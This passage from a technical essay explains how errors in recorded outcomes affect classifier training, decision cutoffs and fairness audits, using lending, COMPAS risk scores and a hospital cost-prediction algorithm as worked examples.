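The equality holds for every person and every score, so it also holds for the average loss of any classifier. In a large enough sample, minimizing the corrected loss on flawed records gives the same classifier as minimizing the original loss on true outcomes. But dividing by J magnifies random variation, so the correction needs more data.

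### Negative losses and lost convexity

A loss of −0.52 is a reward, and its size has no limit. For log loss, the correction simplifies to a straight line added to the original:

L̃(t, 1) = L(t, 1) − (a1/J)·t and L̃(t, 0) = L(t, 0) + (a0/J)·t.

For an applicant with a recorded repayment, the loss keeps falling as the score rises. A logistic regression with a few covariates can't lower the loss much this way, because raising one applicant's score also raises the scores of similar applicants with recorded defaults. A neural network may be flexible enough to fit each applicant separately.

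Suppose a model can choose a separate score for each combination of covariates, and a share s of the applicants with some combination have a recorded 1. The corrected log loss is then lowest at a predicted probability of (s − a0)/J, the same formula the lender used to correct a recorded probability. With the error rates above, s = 45% gives a prediction of 50%. But if s is above 80% or below 10%, the loss has no minimum, and training pushes the prediction towards 1 or 0. This always happens with a combination that occurs only once, because its s is either 0 or 1. *SIGUA* (2018), a paper on training neural networks with noisy labels, warns that the correction leads to negative losses and overfitting in flexible models, and describes a version that keeps the loss from going below zero.

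The correction can also make a convex loss non-convex. A convex loss never curves downwards, so any local minimum is also a global one. Natarajan and colleagues proved that the corrected loss stays convex if the original is convex and has the same second derivative for both outcomes. The second derivative of L̃(t, 1) is then (1 − a0 − a1)/J times the original, which equals the original. Log loss and squared loss meet this condition.

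The hinge loss used in support vector machines does not stay convex after the correction. At score t, the uncorrected loss is max(0, 1 − t) for a true 1 and max(0, 1 + t) for a true 0. With a0 = 0.1 and a1 = 0.2, the slope of the corrected loss for a recorded 1 drops from −1.29 to −1.57 as the score rises past −1, so the curve bends downwards there. In a large sample, the average corrected loss is still close to the average loss on true outcomes, which is convex. Natarajan and colleagues therefore suggest minimizing the largest convex function that lies below the average corrected loss, but they acknowledge that this function is generally difficult to compute.

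Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, keep the original loss but weight each record by the true probability of its recorded outcome divided by the recorded probability of that outcome. If an applicant has a recorded repayment probability of 17%, the true probability is (0.17 − 0.1)/0.7 = 10%, so a recorded repayment gets a weight of 10/17 = 0.59 and a recorded default gets 90/83 = 1.08. The weights are never negative if the recorded probability lies between a0 and 1 − a1, so a convex loss stays convex. The method works with any of the usual losses, but the analyst must estimate the recorded probabilities before training the classifier.

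### Moving the cutoff

A lender that only needs yes-or-no decisions can leave the loss alone and change the cutoff. By the misclassification equation, the true probability exceeds c exactly when the recorded probability exceeds

a0 + J·c.

The table gives this cutoff for three pairs of error rates. The last column uses the error rates from the earlier example of undetected reoffending.

| Cutoff on the true probability | a0 = a1 = 10% | a0 = 10%, a1 = 20% | a0 = 0, a1 = 30% |
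|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| 80% | 74% | 66% | 56% |
| 90% | 82% | 73% | 63% |

One entry does not change because, when errors are equally common in both directions and the cutoff is 50%, the correct cutoff on recorded data is also 50% at any error rate below one half. This is the main reason researchers often describe outcome noise as benign. Most machine-learning studies judge classifiers by accuracy, the share of correct predictions, and a 50% cutoff maximizes accuracy. More generally, the cutoff stays the same only if c = a0/(a0 + a1), which is 33% when a0 is 10% and a1 is 20%.

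The lender can also build the new cutoff into training. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*, multiply the loss by 1 − α for every recorded 1 and by α for every recorded 0, with α = a0 + J·c. To see why this works, consider an applicant with true probability p and recorded probability p′ = a0 + J·p. Approving the applicant has an expected weighted cost of α(1 − p′), and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − α)p′. The difference is

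α − p′ = J·(c − p).

With true outcomes and weights based on c, the difference would be c − p. The noise shrinks every difference in cost by a factor of J but never changes its sign. Because the weights are positive, a convex loss such as the hinge loss remains convex. The result shows that two methods already in use, weighted logistic regression and support vector machines with unequal weights, tolerate label noise if the weights are right.

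Natarajan and colleagues choose α by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on held-out records. If the labels in those records are also noisy, accuracy is highest when the classifier predicts a positive whenever the probability of a positive recorded label exceeds 50%. Cross-validation therefore tends to select α = 1/2, even when the correct value is 0.45 or 0.35.

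Some decisions don't require knowing the error rates. A lender that approves the best-ranked 30% of applicants will approve the same people whether it ranks them by true or recorded repayment probability, because noise with a positive J preserves the ranking. The lender also doesn't need the error rates to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of repayers and defaulters that it classifies correctly. The best cutoff on the true probability for this goal is the true repayment rate, and Natarajan and colleagues show that the matching cutoff on recorded data is the recorded repayment rate, which the lender can look up.

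### When an unmoved cutoff is not enough

The cutoff argument assumes that the model can learn the recorded probability at every x, which many models can't do. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2009) constructed a case with four examples in which symmetric noise ruins a classifier that would be perfect without it. Boosting algorithms add up weighted votes from simple rules. The result covers those, such as AdaBoost and LogitBoost, that minimize a convex loss which falls to zero for confident correct predictions.

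A logistic regression with two covariates and no intercept illustrates the case. All four applicants repay, but each recorded outcome has a 10% chance of being flipped. The weights that minimize the expected log loss are about 2.9 for the first covariate and 3.5 for the second, and the last column shows the resulting scores.

| Applicants | First covariate | Second covariate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
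| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.03 |

A positive score means approval, so the model refuses two of the four repayers. A rule based on the first covariate alone would approve all four, but it would need a weight of 40 to give the applicants with a value of 0.05 a confident score of 2. The first applicant's score would then also be 40, and the loss would be about 40 whenever noise turned that applicant's record into a default. Minimizing the loss therefore keeps the first weight small and puts weight on the second covariate, which raises the fourth applicant's score and lowers the scores of the two in the middle.

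Long and Servedio prove that such a dataset exists for every noise rate between zero and one half and every loss of this type. Stopping training early does not help. Changing the cutoff weights doesn't either, because with symmetric noise and c = 1/2 the correct weights are equal, so training is unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover the unbiased loss, because that loss can be negative. The unbiased loss solves the problem, at least with enough data, because its average matches the average loss on true outcomes for every linear rule.

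Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, blame the failure on the restriction to linear models rather than on the convex loss or the boosting algorithm. The example supports this explanation, because a model that could score the three types of applicant separately would give each a repayment probability of 90% and approve them all. But a bank that uses a linear scorecard is subject to this restriction, so it cannot assume that symmetric noise is harmless.

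Label noise can distort decisions even with a flexible model when the two kinds of error have unequal costs. Lenders usually lose more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan, so they set their cutoffs well above 50%. At those cutoffs, the table shows shifts of 6 to 27 percentage points. A lender that sets interest rates needs the probability itself. With 10% errors in each direction, an applicant with a true repayment probability of 95% appears to have one of 86%, so the lender would charge for a 14% risk of default when the true risk is 5%.

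Comparing predictions with the records will not reveal this mistake. Among applicants with a predicted repayment probability of 86%, 86% will have a recorded repayment, so the wrong model will look well calibrated and a corrected one will appear to overpredict repayment. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses estimated error rates to correct the calibration measure as well.

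### Backward and forward correction

Many outcomes have more than two categories. A loan file might distinguish loans repaid on time, repaid late and never repaid. The error rates then form a confusion matrix T, with a row for each true outcome and a column for each recorded one. Here is an invented example:

| True outcome | Recorded on time | Recorded late | Recorded default |
|---|---|---|---|
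| On time | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Late | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Default | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe two ways to use this matrix. Backward correction generalizes the unbiased loss. It lists the loss for each possible outcome and multiplies the list by the inverse of T. In the example, a recorded "on time" costs

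1.127·L(on time) − 0.143·L(late) + 0.016·L(default).

Forward correction applies the usual loss to a changed prediction. Suppose the network gives an applicant probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% for the three true outcomes. Applying T to these gives the probabilities of the three recorded outcomes. The probability of an "on time" record is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 65%, and the other two are 24% and 11%. Training compares these probabilities with the outcome actually recorded. After training, the lender skips this step and uses the network's probabilities for the true outcomes.

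With two outcomes, forward correction turns a predicted probability p into a0 + J·p and computes the log loss against the recorded outcome. This loss is the negative log-likelihood in Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, with a neural network in place of the index x′b. The main difference is that Hausman and colleagues estimate a0 and a1 together with the coefficients, whereas Patrini and colleagues estimate T first and hold it fixed. Patrini and colleagues' estimator of T relies on a version of the plateau argument, because it depends on finding "perfect examples" whose true class is certain. They found that errors in estimating T were the main obstacle to near-perfect robustness.

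Backward correction has the stronger guarantee. For every classifier, its average loss on noisy labels equals the average loss on clean labels. Forward correction guarantees only that the right classifier minimizes the loss, and only if the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. But forward correction did better in the experiments. It doesn't require inverting a matrix, and *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) identifies inversion as a source of numerical instability. Its log loss is also minus the logarithm of a probability, so it can't fall below zero, and training a neural network can't lower it without limit. For a small linear model with plenty of data, I expect backward correction's stronger guarantee to matter more.

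Both corrections assume that error rates are the same for everyone with the same true outcome. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the unbiased loss to error rates that vary from case to case, but the analyst must know the rate for every case. Error rates that differ between racial groups are a simpler version of this problem.

### Losses that need no error rates

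Some losses tolerate symmetric noise without any correction. Suppose that the losses for the two outcomes always add up to the same constant, L(t, 1) + L(t, 0) = C, and that each record is wrong with probability a. A true repayer's expected loss is then

(1 − a)·L(t, 1) + a·L(t, 0) = (1 − 2a)·L(t, 1) + a·C.

The same holds for a true defaulter. Noise rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the best classifier is the same for any a below one half, even within a restricted class of models. Natarajan and colleagues credit this symmetry condition to Ghosh and colleagues.

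Absolute error, the distance between the predicted probability and the outcome, meets the condition because its losses under the two outcomes always sum to 1. A prediction of 90%, for example, has a loss of 0.1 if the applicant repays and 0.9 if not. Log loss does not meet it, because the sum goes to infinity as the prediction nears 0 or 1. But absolute error can't produce probabilities. If 70% of similar applicants repay, a prediction of 70% has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a prediction of 100% has an expected loss of only 0.3. Minimizing absolute error therefore pushes every prediction to 0 or 1, which suits a lender with a cutoff of 50% but few others.

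Generalized cross-entropy is a compromise between log loss and absolute error. If p is the probability that the model gave to the recorded outcome, the loss is (1 − p^q)/q, which approaches log loss as q goes to 0 and equals absolute error at q = 1. At q = 0.7, a common setting, the loss on a single wrong record is at most 1.43. This limits the influence of outliers, but the noise tolerance is only approximate.

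*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) introduced a method that also works when error rates are unequal and unknown. It takes the loss on each person's own record and subtracts the loss from comparing one random person's prediction with another random person's record. If the loss counts wrong decisions, the average difference equals −2 times the covariance between decisions and recorded outcomes. That covariance is J times the covariance with true outcomes, so the error rates scale the covariance but don't change which classifier is best.

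The basic peer loss may also give the wrong cutoff. A classifier maximizes this covariance by approving everyone whose repayment probability is above the population average, so if 70% of applicants repay, the cutoff is 70%. A lender that wants a cutoff of 80% has to add an extra weight to the loss, and it needs the error rates to choose that weight.

Peer loss and loss correction can also fail for rare types of applicant. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) compares them with a network that memorizes its training data and reproduces the mix of labels it saw for each type of case. Both methods very probably improve on memorization for common cases, but they have a substantial chance of doing worse for rare ones. Suppose a type of applicant who always repays appears three times in the training data, and each record has a 20% chance of being wrong. There is a 10% chance that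 at least two of the three records are wrong. If exactly two are, the memorizing network predicts a repayment probability of 33%, and loss correction lowers it to (0.33 − 0.2)/0.6 = 22%, even further from the true 100%. With 300 such applicants, it would be practically impossible for most of the records to be wrong.

### How the methods compare now

Older benchmark scores are mainly of historical interest. In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues flipped 20% of the training outcomes in German credit data and trained a classifier with the unbiased log loss, which reached 71.8% accuracy. The larger class made up 70% of the dataset, so always predicting that class would have been almost as accurate.

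Recent comparisons mostly use neural networks that classify images. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports the accuracy of networks trained with ordinary log loss, without any correction for noise, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. With artificial noise, where the chance of error depended on the image, accuracy was 75% at 20% noise, 58% at 40% and 37% at 60%. With labels from human annotators, accuracy ranged from 85% for the cleanest set of labels to 62% for the worst. In theory, flexible models with unlimited data should cope with a good deal of noise, but real networks have limited data and memorize many of the wrong labels.

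Robust losses now seem to outperform corrections based on a confusion matrix, at least with artificial noise. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that its robust loss, ANTIDOTE, beat forward correction and two other matrix-based methods on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Heavy noise in real data is harder to handle, and *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that robust losses often fall short when noise is severe. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) makes the same point and notes that accurate confusion matrices are hard to estimate and may not be available in practice.

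Many newer methods select samples instead. They treat records with a small loss as correct and discard or relabel the rest. DivideMix, for example, splits the data into clean and noisy sets according to the loss, then trains on the noisy set without relying on its labels.

I doubt that these rankings carry over to lending. If a picture clearly shows a cat, a label of "dog" is probably a mistake. But an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying defaults one time in five, and the record of that default is correct. A method that discards surprising outcomes would throw away many real defaults and make the remaining applicants look too safe. Accuracy on images is also weak evidence of performance at an 80% cutoff. For a lender with reasonable estimates of a0 and a1, forward correction or a shifted cutoff is the better starting point.

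### Decision costs and wrong outcomes

Cutoffs come from costs. Babii, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Binary choice with asymmetric loss in a data-rich environment*, give a general method for turning costs into a classifier. The decision-maker first specifies the cost of each combination of decision and outcome, which may vary with covariates or group membership. The best rule is to predict a 1 when its probability exceeds

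c(x) = extra cost of a false positive / (extra cost of a false positive + extra cost of a false negative),

where "extra" means compared with the right decision for the same person. If a lender loses $4,000 by approving a defaulter and $1,000 by refusing a repayer, c is 4,000/5,000 = 80%. To train the classifier, the lender gives each defaulter a weight of 4 and each repayer a weight of 1, then runs any standard method, such as logistic regression, boosting or a neural network. Babii and colleagues prove that this leads to the best decisions without any assumption about the shape of P(Y = 1 | x), provided that the model is flexible enough.

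These are the weights of Natarajan and colleagues with α = c, which is correct only if the outcomes are recorded without error. With 10% errors in each direction, α should be 0.74, so a recorded default should count 0.74/0.26 = 2.8 times as much as a recorded repayment. A lender that keeps the ratio of 4 applies a cutoff of 87.5% to the true probability of repayment, as in the earlier example, which would be right if a default cost $7,000. If instead a0 is 10% and a1 is 20%, no applicant's recorded probability of repayment can exceed 80%, the cutoff implied by a ratio of 4, so the lender approves nobody. The correct ratio is then 0.66/0.34 = 1.9.

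Babii and colleagues apply their method to bail, using data that the news organization ProPublica compiled on 8,227 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The data include scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. African American defendants had twice the false positive rate of other defendants. Half of the defendants were African American, and a third of all defendants had a recorded new offense within two years.

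Babii and colleagues increase the weight of false positives for African American defendants in the loss function until the false positive rates match. This also raises the cutoff for that group, so the classifier misses more reoffenders in that group. They present the weights as a transparent statement of the policy choice. They cite Chouldechova's result that no rule can satisfy every fairness criterion when groups reoffend at different rates, and leave the choice of criterion to the decision-maker.

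The analysis treats recorded reoffending as the truth. If 30% of reoffenders escape detection and nobody has a false record, a court that considers wrongful detention and wrongful release equally bad should detain defendants whose probability of recorded reoffending exceeds 35%. If the loss function weights the two errors equally, the court will instead use a threshold of 50%, which corresponds to a 71% probability of actually reoffending. It will then act as if wrongly detaining someone were 2.5 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone.

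Undetected crime also distorts the false positive rates that the court is trying to equalize, just as wrong repayment records did in the lender's audit. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 defendants reoffend in one group and 400 of 1,000 in another, and that 30% of reoffenders in each group go undetected. A classifier flags 70% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups, so the true false positive rate is 20% in each. But the first group's 580 recorded non-reoffenders include 180 undetected reoffenders, and the classifier flags 206 of the 580, or 35.5%. In the second group, it flags 204 of 720 recorded non-reoffenders, or 28.3%. A court that saw this gap would penalize false positives more heavily for the first group, which would make the true rates unequal.

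## When outcome errors differ between groups

In the examples so far, both groups had the same error rates. With equal rates, errors in recorded outcomes shrink the gap between two groups by the factor J but never reverse it. If the rates differ, the recorded gap can be too small, too large or of the wrong sign.

We apply the misclassification equation to each group separately, using that group's a0 and a1. The true repayment rates are again 60% in group 1 and 40% in group 0.

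| Errors in group 1 | Errors in group 0 | Recorded repayment rates | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% and 40% | 20 points |
| 10% in each direction | 10% in each direction | 58% and 42% | 16 points |
| None | 25% of repayments missed | 60% and 30% | 30 points |
| A sixth of repayments missed | A sixth of defaults missed | 50% and 50% | 0 |
| 20% of repayments missed | 20% of defaults missed | 48% and 52% | −4 points |

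Errors can also create a gap where none exists. If both groups truly repaid at a rate of 50%, failing to record a quarter of group 0's repayments would produce a recorded gap of 12.5 percentage points.

A classifier trained on such records gives scores that mean different things in different groups. Suppose the records miss a quarter of group 0's repayments but none of group 1's, and the model's scores equal the probability of a recorded repayment. An applicant from group 1 with a score of 60% has a 60% chance of repaying, but an applicant from group 0 with the same score has a chance of 60/0.75 = 80%. A lender with a cutoff of 70% rejects both, although the group 0 applicant's true chance is above the cutoff. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, prove more generally that a score equally well calibrated for all groups on recorded outcomes is also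 equally well calibrated on true outcomes when the groups have the same error rates, but generally not when the rates differ.

### Health-care costs as a record of illness

The best-documented case comes from American hospitals, which use commercial software to choose patients for programs that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to study one widely used product. The programs are meant for patients with complex health needs, but the software predicts next year's medical costs. It does not use race as an input.

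An audit against costs would have found little racial bias in the risk score, because at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An audit against illness would have found that at the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients (an average of 4.8 versus 3.8). The results differ because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely explanations include barriers to getting care and mistrust of doctors. An accurate prediction of costs therefore understates the needs of Black patients.

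To measure the effect on admissions, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they were trained to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

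| Outcome used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models select very different groups of people, even though they differ only moderately in which outcomes they predict well. A developer who compared only predictive accuracy would have had little reason to suspect a problem with costs.

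The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Training on an index of health and cost instead of cost alone reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors, who made the final enrollment decisions, had corrected much less of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those they enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

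Diagnosed chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of illness, since patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. If this happens more often to Black patients, these figures understate the true disparity. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's diagnosis, and they also show that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure at equal scores.

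### How much hidden crime would overturn an audit

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the recorded outcome with a better measure. A court can't do this because it has no measure of who committed a crime without being arrested, but it can still ask how many undetected offenders it would take to change an audit's conclusion.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, answer this question for COMPAS, the risk score from the Florida data described above. They assume that nobody has a false arrest on record and that arrests capture all reoffending by Black defendants. Let α be the proportion of White defendants who reoffended without a recorded arrest. The second assumption is a simplification, and one can also read α as the extra share that police miss among White defendants compared with Black defendants. They fix α but make no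 assumption about which White defendants it includes.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 White defendants have a recorded new arrest. Measured against recorded arrests, COMPAS has a false negative rate of 48%, so it rated 192 of the 400 as low risk, and a false positive rate of 23%, so it rated 138 of the other 600 as high risk. Let α be 12%, the value at which White and Black defendants reoffend equally often. Then 120 of the 600 reoffended without a recorded arrest, which leaves 480 true non-reoffenders and 520 true reoffenders. If COMPAS rated all 120 as high risk, the true false positive rate is 18/480, or 4%, and the true false negative rate is 192/520, or 37%. If it rated them all as low risk, the rates are 138/480, or 29%, and 312/520, or 60%.

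COMPAS has a higher recorded false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher recorded false negative rate for White defendants. Equal rates of reoffending would not remove these differences, although some defenders of the score attributed them to different rates. The true gap in false positive rates is smaller than the recorded one only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23% of the defendants whose reoffending went unrecorded as high risk, and the true gap in false negative rates is smaller only if it rated more than 52% of them as high risk. At most one gap can therefore be smaller than recorded, and for most values between 23% and 52% both are larger.

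The defenders' other argument was that COMPAS is well calibrated, meaning that defendants of both races with the same score are rearrested equally often. Fogliato and colleagues find this conclusion fragile. In a regression of rearrest on score and race, race could become statistically significant if 4% of White defendants were hidden offenders, and 7% might be enough regardless of which defendants they were. A second test compares the races at each score from 1 to 10. Twenty hidden offenders are enough to change its result if they all have a score of 8, and 30 are enough if the number who can share a score is limited.

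Outcome errors can also make a well-calibrated score appear miscalibrated. In sentencing data from Pennsylvania, a score the researchers built appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders, but it could have been well calibrated if 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest. In that case, adjusting the score to match arrests would have introduced a bias.

These thresholds are worst cases for statistical significance. Twenty people at one score can push a test past the 5% level without making the score much less useful, and there is no evidence that hidden offenders cluster there. The thresholds show that the test result is weak evidence of calibration, not that COMPAS is miscalibrated. Stronger assumptions about who escapes arrest would narrow the range, but *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which reproduces the bounds with a general-purpose algorithm, warns that unrealistic assumptions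 give a false sense of security. The type of crime also matters. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which White people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offenses. For violent crime, they report limited evidence that differences in policing are not a major factor.

### Fair on the records, unfair in fact

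A lender can enforce equalized odds only on recorded outcomes when it trains its classifier. Suppose its recorded true and false positive rates are 80% and 20% in both groups. Group 1's records are correct, but a quarter of group 0's 400 repayments are recorded as defaults. Group 0's records therefore show 300 repayers, 240 of whom got loans, and 700 defaulters, 140 of whom got loans.

If the errors are unrelated to the covariates, the classifier approved the 100 misrecorded repayers at the same 80% rate as other repayers, which accounts for 80 approvals. That leaves 60 approvals among the 600 true defaulters. The actual false positive rate in group 0 is therefore 10%, half the rate in group 1, so the classifier violates equalized odds.

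The true positive rates remained equal because the recorded repayers in group 0 were still a random sample of the true repayers. Liao and Naghizadeh (2023), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove this for a lender that sets a separate cutoff for each group and whose records miss some repayments in the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity also holds, since it does not involve outcomes. If the records instead show some defaults as repayments, the recorded defaulters are a random sample of the true defaulters, so equality of false positive rates still holds. The table shows which criteria, if met on the records, are also met in truth when only one group's records contain errors.

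| Error in one group's records | Demographic parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed repayments | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Missed defaults | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Both | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A fairness criterion that is robust to wrong records can still lead to bad decisions. Liao and Naghizadeh show that when the records miss repayments in the disadvantaged group, a lender bound by demographic parity or equal true positive rates raises its cutoff for both groups, so it refuses more good applicants in each and earns less. Without a fairness constraint, the errors would affect only decisions about the disadvantaged group. Robustness is also not a sufficient reason to choose demographic parity, because Hardt and colleagues' objections to it still apply.

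A fairness constraint can also create unfairness, as in the example of undetected reoffending. When a quarter of group 0's repayments are misrecorded as defaults, the perfect classifier has a recorded false positive rate of 100/700, or 14%, in group 0 and zero in group 1. A lender required to equalize these rates could approve 57 of the 400 defaulters in group 1. Defaulters in group 1 would then have a 14% chance of a loan, while those in group 0 would have none.

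In *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors*, Basu, Hammarlund and colleagues (2021) also conclude, using a general framework, that equalized-odds constraints may increase algorithmic discrimination when the outcome contains errors. In their framework, such discrimination requires both measurement error in the outcome or the predictors and endogenous selection into the data, as when a lender observes repayment only for applicants it judged creditworthy. They conclude that removing either condition would eliminate the discrimination. This must depend on how they define discrimination, because in the example of the perfect classifier, the constraint makes the true false positive rates unequal even though the data cover every applicant.

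Errors in one group's recorded outcomes can harm another group whose records are correct. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, consider two identical groups, one with correct outcomes and one with random errors at the same rate in both directions. A classifier that ignores group membership has the same true positive rate in both. But in the group with errors, some recorded positives are really negatives, so its recorded true positive rate is a mixture of the true positive and false positive rates. The two groups' recorded rates can match only if the classifier's true positive and false positive rates are equal, in which case it approves good and bad applicants equally often and is useless.

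A milder version of this appeared when Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of women's outcomes, and none of the men's, in a standard dataset for predicting income. Requiring equal true positive rates raised the false positive rate among men from 47% to 84% and cut the accuracy of predictions about them from 80% to 73%.

### Correcting the loss and the constraint

Wang and colleagues propose correcting both parts of the training problem. For the loss, they use Natarajan and colleagues' unbiased correction with the error rates of each person's group. If 25% of repayers in group 0 are recorded as defaulters and the records contain no other errors, a predicted repayment probability of 90% for a recorded repayer gives a loss of 0.105 in group 1 and (0.105 − 0.25 × 2.303)/0.75 = −0.63 in group 0. The lower loss in group 0 makes up for the repayers recorded as defaulters.

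For the constraint, they estimate each group's true positive rate as

(1 − a1) × recorded true positive rate + a1 × recorded false positive rate,

with a similar formula for the false positive rate. In the lender's example this gives 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% for group 0, when the correct figure is 80%. The other formula gives a false positive rate of 20%, when the correct figure is 10%. The corrected constraint would therefore detect a gap in true positive rates that does not exist and miss the real gap in false positive rates.

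The mistake is in the derivation, which assumes that the classifier's decision is independent of the true outcome given the recorded one. But a repayer wrongly recorded as a defaulter still has a repayer's income and debts, so the classifier is more likely to approve that person than a real defaulter. The assumption conflicts with the paper's own error model, in which errors do not depend on the covariates. It also leads to the claim that equalized odds on recorded outcomes guarantees equalized odds on true outcomes if both groups have the same error rates. The example of undetected reoffending contradicts this claim, because false positive rates there were equal on true outcomes but not on recorded ones.

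Formulas that fit the error model follow from the misclassification equation. Within each group,

true positive rate = [P(Ŷ = 1, Y′ = 1) − a0·P(Ŷ = 1)] / [P(Y′ = 1) − a0]

false positive rate = [(1 − a1)·P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1, Y′ = 1)] / [1 − a1 − P(Y′ = 1)].

In group 0, 38% of applicants were approved, 30% were recorded as repaying, and 24% were both. The formulas correctly return 0.24/0.30 = 80% and (0.75 × 0.38 − 0.24)/(0.75 − 0.30) = 10%.

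Wang and colleagues tested their method by adding errors to the training outcomes of public datasets and evaluating the classifiers on clean outcomes. On the income data, ordinary training with an equalized-odds constraint gave a gap of 8.4 points between men and women and 76% accuracy. Correcting both the loss and the constraint with known error rates reduced the gap to 1.5 points and raised accuracy to 81%. Because the test changed both together, the improvement may come entirely from the corrected loss. On the German credit data, which cover only 1,000 people, the correction increased the gap from 2.7 to 11.8 points.

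They also adapt peer loss, which requires only each group's Youden index, J. Outcome errors multiply a group's average peer loss by its J, so a group with worse records would count for less in training. Dividing each person's loss by their group's J corrects this. On the German data, this method reduced the gap to exactly zero with 70% accuracy, but approving everyone would produce almost the same figures.

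### Outcomes that the decision changes

All these corrections assume that the decision does not affect the errors. This is false in the hospital program, because enrolled patients get closer supervision, which generates costs whether or not they are very ill. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed Obermeyer and colleagues' data, treating medical need and high cost as yes-or-no variables.

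| Patients | No need, recorded as need (a0) | Need, recorded as no need (a1) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 38% | 0.25 |
| Not enrolled | 37% | 39% | 0.24 |
| Enrolled | 64% | 13% | 0.23 |

Using the wrong row can produce an impossible probability. An enrolled patient with a true 50% chance of need has a 0.64 + 0.23 × 0.5 = 75.5% chance of being recorded as in need. If an analyst corrects this figure with the error rates for all patients, the result is (0.755 − 0.37)/0.25 = 154%.

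Guerdan and colleagues instead predict two outcomes for each patient, the need that would arise with enrollment and the need that would arise without it. To predict need with enrollment, they train a model on enrolled patients with the unbiased loss and the error rates for enrolled patients. But enrolled patients differ from the population, since doctors chose them. The method therefore also weights each patient by

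P(enrolled) / P(enrolled | x).

If the hospital enrolls 10% of all patients but 40% of those with a certain medical history, each enrolled patient with this history gets a weight of 0.25, and each enrolled patient who had a 5% chance of enrollment gets a weight of 2. The model for need without enrollment uses the unenrolled patients, their error rates and the corresponding weights. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the weighted, corrected loss has the same average as the ordinary loss would if we observed everyone's true outcome under the decision in question.

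The proof assumes that error rates are constant among people who received the same decision, so it does not cover rates that also differ by race. Where they do, a hospital would have to estimate a separate rate for each combination of race and enrollment. The proof also requires that every type of patient has some chance of each decision, and that the covariates include everything that affects both the decision and the outcome. The last condition is doubtful when doctors enroll patients because of something they noticed during a consultation. Even when all the conditions hold, dividing by a J of 0.23 multiplies random variation by more than four.

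### Several proxies for one outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues improved the hospital software by finding a better outcome for it to predict. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, object that removing racial bias from one proxy does not remove it from others. They propose treating health as a latent (not directly observed) variable and using several proxies for it at once.

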